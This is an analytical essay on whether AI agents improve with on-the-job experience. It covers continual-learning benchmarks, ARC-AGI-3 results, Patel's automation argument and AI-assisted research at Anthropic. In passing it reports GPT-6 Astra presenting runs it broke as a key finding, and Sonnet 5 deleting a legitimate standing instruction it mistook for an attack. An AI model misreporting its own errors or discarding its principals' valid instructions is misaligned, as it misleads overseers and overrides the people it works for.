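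How much an agent improves can also depend on how closely its tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) built streams of programming, research and language tasks in which later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and compared them with streams that offered no such guarantee. The related streams made it easier to tell which memory systems learned quickly. On the ordinary streams and on separate test tasks, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. A gain measured on deliberately related tasks therefore probably overstates what the same agent would gain in a job with more varied work.

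In a varied job, an agent's performance depends heavily on when it applies a lesson. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested agents on 12 rounds of code repair involving several families of tasks. With everything else held fixed, the same useful skill could raise or lower overall performance depending on which tasks the agent could retrieve it for. Someone assessing a product should ask for results on the buyer's mix of work, including some tasks where the saved lessons don't apply and some where the facts have changed.

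A gain may also have little to do with the content of the lessons. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, unrelated notes helped two agents. Extra attempts can also raise scores. The agent in the steam-pipe example could try each question in the stream up to three times, and it averaged 16.9 points more than the model without memory. A version limited to one try, which also learned somewhat differently, was only 3.3 points ahead. This is another reason to require equal computation when comparing agents with and without memory.

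Finally, forecasters need to see the score alongside the gain. Xue and colleagues modified Hermes so that it had to consult its saved material before acting on tasks that depended on earlier sessions. The gain from memory rose from 0.13 to 0.17, but the score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The modified agent appeared to learn more only because its score without memory fell even further.

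## Whether stronger models learn more from experience

Newer models have already replaced most of the ones in these tests. To apply the results to next year's agents, a forecaster has to assume how the gain from experience changes as models improve. The gain could grow, because a better model takes better notes and uses them better, or shrink, because a better model needs less help.

A better model usually scores higher both with and without experience, so whether it gains more from experience depends on which score rises faster. A strong model that is new to a database will write good queries on its first day, so notes on how to write queries won't help it much. But it can't know from general ability that a certain manager says "sales" to mean orders. As models get stronger, the gain from experience should therefore shrink where the lessons are general skills, and hold up or grow where they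 are facts about one workplace.

### Slay the Spire

The boldest claim that stronger models learn more from experience comes from Anthropic. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the model play Slay the Spire, a card game in which players build a deck as they fight through several acts and start over when they lose. Being able to keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

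Anthropic's announcement doesn't include scores, the number of games or a description of the setup, so it's unclear what "three times" means. If notes raised Opus 4.8's score from 10 points to 11 and Fable 5's from 20 to 23, Fable 5's gain would be three times as large in points but only 1.5 times as large in percentage terms (15% versus 10%). It's also hard to rule out luck without the game counts. Reaching the final act in 3 games out of 20 instead of 1 could easily be luck, but 12 instead of 4 probably wouldn't be.

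It's also unclear whether the notes carried over from one game to the next. Anthropic presents the result alongside a claim that Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks. If the notes only helped the model keep track of the game in progress, the test measured performance on one long task rather than on-the-job improvement.

These details would naturally appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a document of more than 300 pages on the model's abilities and risks, but its contents list has no entry for Slay the Spire or memory among the capability tests. The contents lists of the July *System Card* for Opus 5 and the September *System Card* for Fable 5.1 don't either. The Fable 5 list does include a failure to use memory, among examples of the model falling short of human researchers. The model risked disrupting a meeting because it didn't check its memory,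 which contained a solution.

Claude may also have known a lot about the game before it took any notes. ndwang points out in *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* that people have discussed strategy for the original online for years. The sequel has less familiar rules, and an earlier Opus model struggled with one of them. An effect called doom kills an enemy only at the end of the enemy's turn, after it has attacked. Opus got the timing right only some of the time, but it never recorded its confusion in its notes or tried an experiment to check. A model that did both would gain more from the same notes file.

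Letta, a company that makes a harness for agents with memory, found differences of this kind between models. In its private test, Context-Bench V2, an agent starts with an already messy memory, and a language model grades what the agent does with it. In one task, the memory held three dated corrections about office orders when a new complaint arrived. Fable 5 worked out a general rule, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, added a fourth correction. Opus 5 removed outdated entries that weaker models left in place.

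However, models that are good at other tasks aren't always good at using memory. GLM-5.2 did well on programming tests but was among the worst at writing and following its memory. Sonnet 5 once deleted a legitimate standing instruction because it mistook the instruction for an attack. Letta's results show why stronger models might gain more from experience, but Letta graded how agents handle their memory, not how much their work improves.

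### ARC-AGI-3

Many more models have scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and gets a few controls but no instructions (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels require the player to combine what it learned on earlier ones, so each game is a little like a short task stream.

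The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (actions a typical person needs / actions the model needs)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A very efficient model can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game. Thinking between actions does not lower the score, and later levels count for more. The main scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private.

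The table shows scores at launch and later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4: 0.2% | Opus 4.6: 0.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6: 7.8% | Opus 5: 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6: 99.95% | Sonnet 5.5: 72.4% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 35.0% |
| November | GPT-6.2: 100% | Fable 5.2: 97.7% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 99.1% |

In eight months, the best models went from almost complete failure on ARC-AGI-3 to the maximum score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Smaller models still do badly. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.8% in October.

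This is strong evidence that models have become much better at learning an unfamiliar environment while they work in it. But it doesn't measure how much the models gained from earlier levels, because nobody reset them before each level for comparison. The games are also short, with fixed rules, and the foundation designed each one to differ from the rest, so the test shows little about whether models can carry lessons from one game to another.

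### How the harness changes the answer

The July and September scores for OpenAI's models aren't directly comparable, because the harness changed. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize later added a second harness that also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and compacts it when it gets too long. GPT-6's 99.95% matches its result with the second harness, while GPT-5.6's 7.8% came from the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got 38.3% from GPT-5.6 Sol by retaining its reasoning. François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, accepts such settings if they are available to all users and weren't made for the test.

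The two harnesses allow a rough comparison of how much different models benefit from keeping more of their experience. Astra's results also vary with reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The last column is the equivalent of normalized gain.

| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only (%) | With retained reasoning (%) | Improvement (points) | Share of remaining room (%) |
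|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 | 30.5 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 96 |
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 96 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 97 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 98 |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 95 |

Retained reasoning helped Astra at maximum effort only slightly more than it helped GPT-5.6 Sol when the gain is measured in points, but almost three times as much when it is measured as a share of the points each model had left to gain. A developer could truthfully report either result, which is a good reason to ask for the underlying scores whenever someone reports only a ratio.

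Astra's results can't show which effort setting learns best, because all the settings finished close to 100%. The improvement was more than twice as large at low effort as at maximum effort, but it mostly reflects how badly each setting did with notes alone.

This comparison has two further problems. OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself, possibly on different games. Models also kept notes in both harnesses, so the test compares two ways of keeping experience rather than performance with and without it.

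Even the standard setup changed during the year. At launch, the prompt told models only that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, posted around the start of June, a revised prompt explicitly invited them to carry information forward. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% at about that time, so the new wording alone didn't produce high scores. The change still makes the launch results harder to compare with later ones.

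### Better learning or better preparation

Higher scores could also come from abilities other than learning. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game in several formats. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as a table of numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions when it received a picture of the same grid, and 6 when it also had a description of the objects and could write code. People need about 10. Each format had only one trial, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the model's main difficulty was seeing the board.

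The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees that perception holds models back. In its tests, a harness with handcrafted strategies raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0% to 97.1% without changing the input format. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness. Whichever explanation is right, the launch scores understated what some models could do with a suitable setup, so part of the later rise may come from newer models depending less on the setup.

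Developers could also generate thousands of similar games and have a model practice on them to teach it what such games are usually like. The foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, either deliberately or by accident. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 used the test's numerical code for colors, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. To make such training harder, the foundation designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to differ from the 25 public ones.

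Scores on the public games are a poor guide. Banwait's agent averaged 59.4% on them in a single pass, but scored 16.5 out of 100 on the hidden competition games, which used a somewhat different scoring formula. The frontier models' scores come from private games, so memorized solutions can't explain them, but practice on similar games could, at least in part. If so, the models started with more relevant experience and might not learn the work of an unfamiliar office any faster.

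### Tests in which stronger models gained less

Continual Learning Bench directly measures how much models gain from experience. However, in late November 2026 the newest models on Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard were GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By then, Snorkel AI was listing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other benchmarks.

Among the models tested, the stronger ones didn't gain more. The radio stream gives the fairest comparison, because every system started from the same score. With the full history in context, GPT-5.4 gained 0.29 per scan, Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.19, and Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained about 0.15 each.

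How an agent stored its experience mattered more than which model it used. On the same stream, Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.27 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 gained nothing with the ACE playbook. The averages over all six streams are also less stable than they look. For GPT-5.4 with a notepad, the leaderboard gives a normalized gain of 15.6%, twice the figure in the original paper. That change is larger than the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

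The table pairs a weaker and a stronger model from the same developer wherever gains were reported for both on the same test. Its data come from the leaderboard, Anthropic's claim, the half-hour research tasks and ReasoningBank's website tasks.

| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire, notes in files | Opus 4.8: not published | Fable 5: three times as much |
| Research tasks, final score | GPT-5.4: +0.2 points | GPT-5.6-Sol: −0.8 |
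| Research tasks, final score | Sonnet 4.6: +7.6 points | Opus 5: −0.9 |
| Continual Learning Bench, full history | Sonnet 4.6: 24.1% | Opus 4.7: 19.5% |
| Continual Learning Bench, full history | Gemini 3 Flash: 15.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 3.6% |
| Website tasks, ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash: +8.3 points | Gemini 2.5 Pro: +7.2 |

The stronger model gained less in five of the six pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, the stronger model would still gain less in at least five of them about one time in nine. The pairs also aren't independent, since two share a set of tasks, two share a benchmark, and Sonnet 4.6 appears twice. Some of the differences, such as the one between the two GPT models, are small enough to be noise.

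Ceilings probably explain only part of the pattern. In the puzzle stream where programming agents edited their own notes, GPT-5.5 had much less room to improve than Sonnet 5, but even at its best it achieved only 9% of its possible improvement, compared with 30% for Sonnet 5. However, the highest achievable score may be well below 100%, in which case these percentages would understate how well a strong model learns.

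Longer context windows can bias the comparison in either direction. If a newer model can fit a whole game or project in its window, the measured benefit of a notes file shrinks, even if the model uses experience better than its predecessor. But if researchers compare a run that keeps its full history with one that resets before every task, a longer window holds more of that history, so the measured gain may grow even if the model learns no better.

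Only three of the pairs compare models more than a few months apart, or from clearly different generations: Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6-Sol, and Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 5. The first and third also compare different classes of model, so the difference may come from size as much as from progress. Only the two GPT models are reasonably comparable, and that comparison shows no clear change. None of these tests covers three generations of one developer's models, both with and without experience.

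The data therefore don't support predicting that stronger models will gain either more or less from experience. They also stop too early to settle the question, because every model in the table came out before September 2026, when GPT-6 reached the top of ARC-AGI-3. A model that learns new games in fewer actions than most people might also learn a new job faster, but none of these comparisons of gains includes such a model.

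## Whether the missing ability holds back automation

Agents in these tests usually improved a little with experience and sometimes got worse. How far this holds back automation depends on how much of an ordinary office job people learn by doing it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known case that the missing ability matters a great deal.

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post online and help write essays. These are short, text-only tasks, yet he rated the models' work five out of ten. The models did improve within a session. A model's suggestions for the first four paragraphs of an essay would be bad, but once Patel had rewritten a paragraph and shown it the result, it could start making good ones. This improvement was lost when the session ended. Claude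 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript, but it couldn't learn his preferences over time, so he kept paying a person to do it.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped there, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He was answering Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who expected companies to automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stalled, because they could collect data on each kind of task. Patel developed the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). The two essays rest on four claims:

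1. Most office work depends on knowledge that people gain on the job.
2. AI systems are bad at gaining it.
3. Nothing else can take its place.
4. A solution is years away.

The experiments in earlier sections mostly support the claim that AI systems are bad at improving on the job. Even the best system in Continual Learning Bench closed only about a quarter of the gap to the maximum score, though the newest models have not been tested on it. The other three claims are more open to dispute.

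### How much of a job people learn by doing it

Patel's December essay describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this misses what makes the biologist useful. Macrophages look different depending on how a laboratory prepares its slides, and she makes a hundred judgments a day that depend on details like this. She learns to make them without anyone building a training program for each.

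METR's comparison of outside contractors with its regular maintainers gives the most concrete figure for the value of such knowledge. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, but the comparison covered only four problems.

| Maintainer's time (minutes) | Contractor's time (minutes) | Ratio | Extra time (minutes) | Contractor's score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69 | 14 | 64 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 81 | 16 | 76 | 1.0 |
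| 5 | 93 | 19 | 88 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 113 | 6 | 93 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.25 means METR couldn't use the fix without further changes. One of the contractors also worked on a slightly different version of the problem.

The ratios vary a lot, but contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer on every problem. This looks more like a fixed period of getting oriented than a permanent disadvantage. METR's set also included a problem that took a maintainer nearly four hours, with no contractor's time to compare. If a contractor had needed about 80 extra minutes on it, the ratio would have been about 1.3. Four cases can't establish this pattern, and longer jobs may draw on more local knowledge. Still, the experiment doesn't show that experience makes employees ten times as productive across a whole job.

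Samuel Albanie, commenting on METR's study, assumes as a rule of thumb that knowing a project well gives a tenfold benefit. He attributes most of this to onboarding, the weeks a new employee spends learning the code, its history and the team's plans, though he notes that METR probably also hires people who are good at this kind of work. Contrary to Patel, he expects agents to get most of the benefits of onboarding once they have access to the chat threads, emails, plans and old terminal logs that an employee sees. Models read far faster than people, but companies don't give them this material, which Albanie calls a "context overhang". The main obstacles he lists are security and file formats designed for people.

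On that basis, Albanie predicted that time horizons would rise faster than METR's original trend, and they have. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the doubling time at about four months, down from seven. But METR's tasks still require little background knowledge and its agents still don't get a company's records, so something other than the context overhang must have caused the rise, and Albanie's explanation remains untested.

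His proposal also covers only what someone has written down. A complete record of messages in the biologist's laboratory might not include a description of what a macrophage looks like on the lab's slides.

In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but argued that other weaknesses were holding models back on most tasks. In mid-2025 they couldn't match what a programmer does in three hours, mainly because they were poor agents or got confused, and local knowledge is of little use to a model that can't finish the task. Now that time horizons are about a week, weak general ability limits models less than it did, so a lack of experience may limit them more.

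It also matters how much people learn on the job and how much they bring with them. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a point-by-point reply to Patel by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an estimate that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, and that a little less than half of the learning happens on the job. The estimate came from Claude Opus, so it is a guess. If it is roughly right, a model's original training could replace more than half of what workers learn. Records of how output rises with years of service across many occupations would be better evidence than this estimate or METR's four bug fixes.

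### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's real work, which is closer to Patel's subject than most benchmarks are. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. It adds that every one of these results would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

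Some of the failures fit Patel's account. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Other failures had little to do with knowing the workplace. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A well-trained researcher should catch that mistake in their first week at any organization.

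In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that no model met the employee standard on any task. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analyzing a data center. If the tasks and grading were the same as in October, one new release closed about half the gap that Fable 5.1 had left, without any experience at Epoch.

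The finding that no model passed any task also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that work. Neither round let a model build up experience over weeks at Epoch, so the test can't show how far such experience would close the remaining gap.

### Notes and long context as a substitute

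Patel compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays only until the first mistake. The teacher then sends the student away and writes instructions based on what went wrong, and the next student has to play from them. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became.

Mowshowitz replies that a model can take in far more than a page of instructions. He argues that if one rewritten paragraph improved the model's suggestions within a session, Patel could save such examples and start every session with them. Patel also complained that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement because the summary of an earlier session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason into the code as a comment, as programmers do for each other, though he hadn't checked whether this worked.

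*Prosaic Continual Learning* turns this into a general plan. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context window and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the model keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day, that half lasts 500 days. By then the developer will have released a better model, which inherits the notes, condenses them and continues the work.

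Two results from earlier sections count against the plan. Repeated rewriting made GPT-5.4's notes worse than having none, and when Zhu and colleagues changed the model that maintained an agent's memory, the agent lost facts it had kept. *Prosaic Continual Learning* accepts that current models are poor at writing and using notes, and proposes training them for it. A model would do a task and write notes, and its reward would depend on how well fresh copies performed later tasks with those notes. About 89% of the later tasks would be similar to the first, 10% would be unrelated and 1% would be identical, so that the model would learn when to use its notes and when to ignore them. The proposal is a sketch that its author hasn't tested.

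Notes also work better for facts than for skills. In PAST-Bench, saved material helped agents much more when they had to remember a fact than when they had to reuse a procedure. Patel had expected something like this. He thought text summaries would be unreliable for practical experience, except in software, where the work itself is text.

### Training a model for one employer

Employers could also train a model on their own work. Greenblatt thinks that simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) with some reinforcement learning would solve Patel's transcript problem, and that an AI system could run the training itself. In his view, nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product because AI companies had simpler improvements to make first.

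Patel objects that doing this for every small part of a job costs too much. Suppose the macrophage task takes ten minutes a day and the biologist's time costs $50 an hour. Automating the task would then save about $8 a day. If engineers charge $2,000 to build a training pipeline, the laboratory needs about 240 working days to recover the money, and by then it may be preparing its slides differently. If an AI agent can build the same pipeline for $50, the laboratory recovers the cost in six days.

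Progress in automated programming therefore weakens Patel's objection even if models never learn as people do. But a cheaper pipeline still needs labeled examples. Somebody has to mark which dots were macrophages, and for many office tasks nobody records whether the result was good.

In June 2025 Patel imagined a model that takes general feedback, writes exercises for the skills it lacks and trains on them, but he thought this sounded really hard. Greenblatt considered human learning less mysterious than this suggests. In his view, people notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. AI systems do the same less well, because they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example. He saw both weaknesses as matters of degree and thought models were improving on both.

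One reply to Patel's December essay is about the company's whole fleet of agents instead of a single agent. The fleet could notice from customers' complaints that it lacked some skill, build thousands of exercises and train the next version on them. It might need a thousand times as many examples as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies at work it could still learn the skill sooner. According to the same reply, this fails where nobody can practice in parallel, such as in winning a war. Negotiating a merger or running a factory through a strike would be hard for the same reason.

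Mowshowitz adds that companies have barely tried to train AI systems on the job. They accept losing money on some new employees for years, and senior staff spend time training them. Few companies have invested anything comparable in an AI system, since a better model would probably have made the effort obsolete within months. The investment would make more sense if releases slowed down, which matters for Patel's 25% figure because it assumes that progress has stopped.

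Together, these substitutes could cover a lot of ordinary work, though none fully replaces an experienced employee's knowledge. Patel's claim that nothing can replace learning on the job is strongest where knowledge is unwritten, feedback is rare and situations never repeat exactly.

### How far away a solution is

In June 2025, Patel offered two bets at even odds. The first was that by 2028 an AI system could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. The second was that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. An AI video editor, for example, would understand Patel's channel and audience after six months as well as a human editor would. He therefore expected AI to handle week-long projects about four years before it could learn on the job like an employee.

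The table compares his forecasts with others.

| Forecaster | Date | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | 2025 | Continual learning "solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027* | June 2025 | Flexible learning during use | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | June 2025 | Learning a job as well as a person does | Probably before Patel's date of 2032 |
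| Patel | June 2025 | The same, for any white-collar job | 50% by 2032 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps 5 to 10 more years |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as continual learning. In December 2025, Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and he agreed that it would be real progress. He compared it with in-context learning, which developers were still improving five years after GPT-3. Douglas could therefore have been right about when a first version would arrive, even if Patel was right about when AI would learn as well as a person.

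With less than a month of 2026 left, no published measurement of gain shows learning that most people would call solved. GPT-6's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is the best sign of rapid progress, but that benchmark measures learning within short games.

In August 2025, before Douglas made his prediction, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". Transformer reports the remark but not the evidence. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks larger systems will develop something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method.

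*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that suitable methods may already exist but that nobody has used them at full scale. Its main examples are two Google designs, Titans and Hope, in which parts of the model update their weights during use. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Serving such models would be expensive. Providers normally save money by processing many customers' requests together on the same weights, and they would lose that saving if each customer's model were different. The essay therefore predicts that large companies would be among the first buyers, since a system that did part of the work of a $200,000 engineer could justify a lot of extra computing.

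Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope probably just forgets a little less. A system that learned like a person would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was facing, and Liu says researchers haven't shown how to do this. If he is right, the cost of serving many sets of weights is a secondary problem.

### AI research with fixed weights

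Programming and AI research are the hardest cases for Patel's argument. Both depend heavily on local knowledge, yet models are taking over a growing share of the work in both, even though their weights, as far as is publicly known, stay fixed between releases.

In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

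Writing code is only part of building an AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training runs, and research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of this combined work AI does. The measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

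*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July, had Claude investigate how people and AI had carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of AI involvement. A model may overrate its own maker's use of AI, so the 26% is uncertain. The rise since February is more convincing, because the same bias would presumably have inflated both figures.

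METR examined the same question with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR found between August and October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. AI alone would then have raised the pace to between 1.7 and 1.8 times the old rate, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that research was not yet twice as fast.

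Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even with wide error margins, these figures rule out a strong version of Patel's argument, in which a model that can't learn on the job can't do work that depends on local knowledge. A model that leads a quarter of the work at a large research company must be getting that knowledge somehow. But other workplaces will probably be harder, for several reasons.

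Programmers keep their work as text, along with its history and often the reasons for each change. A test or a training run can show within minutes or hours whether an idea worked. Anthropic also trains its own model, so it can teach the next version whatever the current one gets wrong, which few law firms or hospitals can do. Patel made an exception for software in both essays, so he didn't add it afterwards to fit these results.

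The work that remains with people also fits his prediction that models would do many tasks without being able to act as employees. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The supervisor of an AL4 task may be supplying the knowledge that Claude lacks, such as which experiments the team has tried and why a colleague distrusts a certain result.

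One of Anthropic's figures still poses a problem for his argument. The company compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude's rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Researchers usually develop this kind of judgment over years of practice, but Claude probably acquired it through new releases.

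Anthropic's experience therefore narrows the argument more than it refutes it. A model's lack of on-the-job experience is a weak reason to expect slow automation where work is written down and quickly checked, and a better one where it isn't. Many jobs contain both kinds of work. An accountant can quickly check whether her reconciliations balance, but she may not know for years whether she gave a client good advice.

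### Whether automated research would come first

Kokotajlo agreed with most of Patel's June essay but expected human-like learning about four years sooner than Patel did. He thinks AI systems will first become superhuman programmers and then take over AI research, so an advance that seems due in 2032 will arrive much earlier. Greenblatt also expects full automation of AI research before AI learns on the job as efficiently as the best people.

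Patel finds it very implausible that millions of copies of a system without a child's ability to learn would discover an algorithm that has eluded people for most of a century. He compares the idea to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale and plans to make it up in volume. He also cites AI companies' spending on environments that train models to use spreadsheets and web browsers, which he argues would be pointless if the companies expected a system that could soon learn such things for itself.

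The spending is weak evidence because customers pay for spreadsheet skills today, so a company would want them even if it expected something better in three years. Patel also concedes that it makes sense to teach common tools once, for every copy.

The joke fails for a different reason, because automated researchers wouldn't have to learn as children do to speed up the research people already do. The reply to his December essay that proposed the fleet of agents also makes this point. If systems write all the code and help analyze experiments, 5 to 15 years of remaining work might take 1 to 3, which would require research to go about five times as fast. At twice the earlier pace, which is METR's estimate, Patel's 5 to 10 years would shrink to 2.5 to 5.

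That calculation assumes that work on learning speeds up as much as everything else, and there is reason to doubt it. METR's estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks. A test of on-the-job improvement may need weeks of simulated work before it produces a result, and faster programming doesn't shorten the wait. On the other hand, the pace could keep rising, and then a fixed factor of two would be too low.

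### Pooling what the copies learn

Patel expects the missing ability to have enormous effects once AI systems have it. People can pass on only part of what they learn on a job, and only slowly. Copies of an AI model could combine everything they learned, so one model would in effect be learning every job in the economy. In June 2025 Patel wrote that such a system might quickly become a superintelligence without further improvement in algorithms. In December he described the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialized agents do jobs and send what they learn to a central model, which trains on it in batches.

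Pooling agents' lessons in a central model works only if the lessons are useful outside the place where an agent learned them. A better way to check a forecast may be useful at other companies, but the model would make mistakes if it assumed that they all store electronics prices in cents because one retailer does. The more jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, as Patel argues they do, the less there is to pool.

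Patel expects diminishing returns even for general lessons. The first thousand copies of a consultant would learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely meet anything new. For example, if each tenfold increase in the number of copies halved the share of useful lessons that none of them had learned, a thousand copies would miss 12.5% of the lessons and a million would miss 1.6%. The other 999,000 copies would therefore add only about 11% of the lessons. For this reason, and because competitors quickly imitate each other's methods, he doubts that the first company to make progress would pull far ahead.

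Combining the lessons is a separate technical problem. Notes from thousands of workplaces would be far too long for one context window, and training them all into the weights risks catastrophic forgetting. Computing power may also be a limit. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs to use 10²⁷, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If AI learned as efficiently as the best people, he reasons, existing hardware would immediately produce vastly superhuman systems. He therefore expects AI to need either more examples than people do or more computing power per example.

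Customers would also have to agree. A bank may let an agent learn from its files but is unlikely to want those lessons in a competitor's agent, and general lessons can't always be separated from confidential details.

Developers can also pool experience more slowly, without on-the-job improvement, by collecting records from many customers who allow it and training the next release on them. *AI 2027* describes developers doing this every week and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. A system updated daily would be hard to distinguish in practice from one that learns on the job, and mistakes would spread just as quickly. If it learned a wrong rule for recognizing macrophages from one laboratory's records, every other laboratory could be using that rule the next day.

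## How much weight a forecast should give it

Forecasters who agree that AI agents learn little on the job can still disagree by many years about when agents will do most office work, partly because they differ in how they treat an ability that AI systems lack.

### Five ways to treat a missing ability

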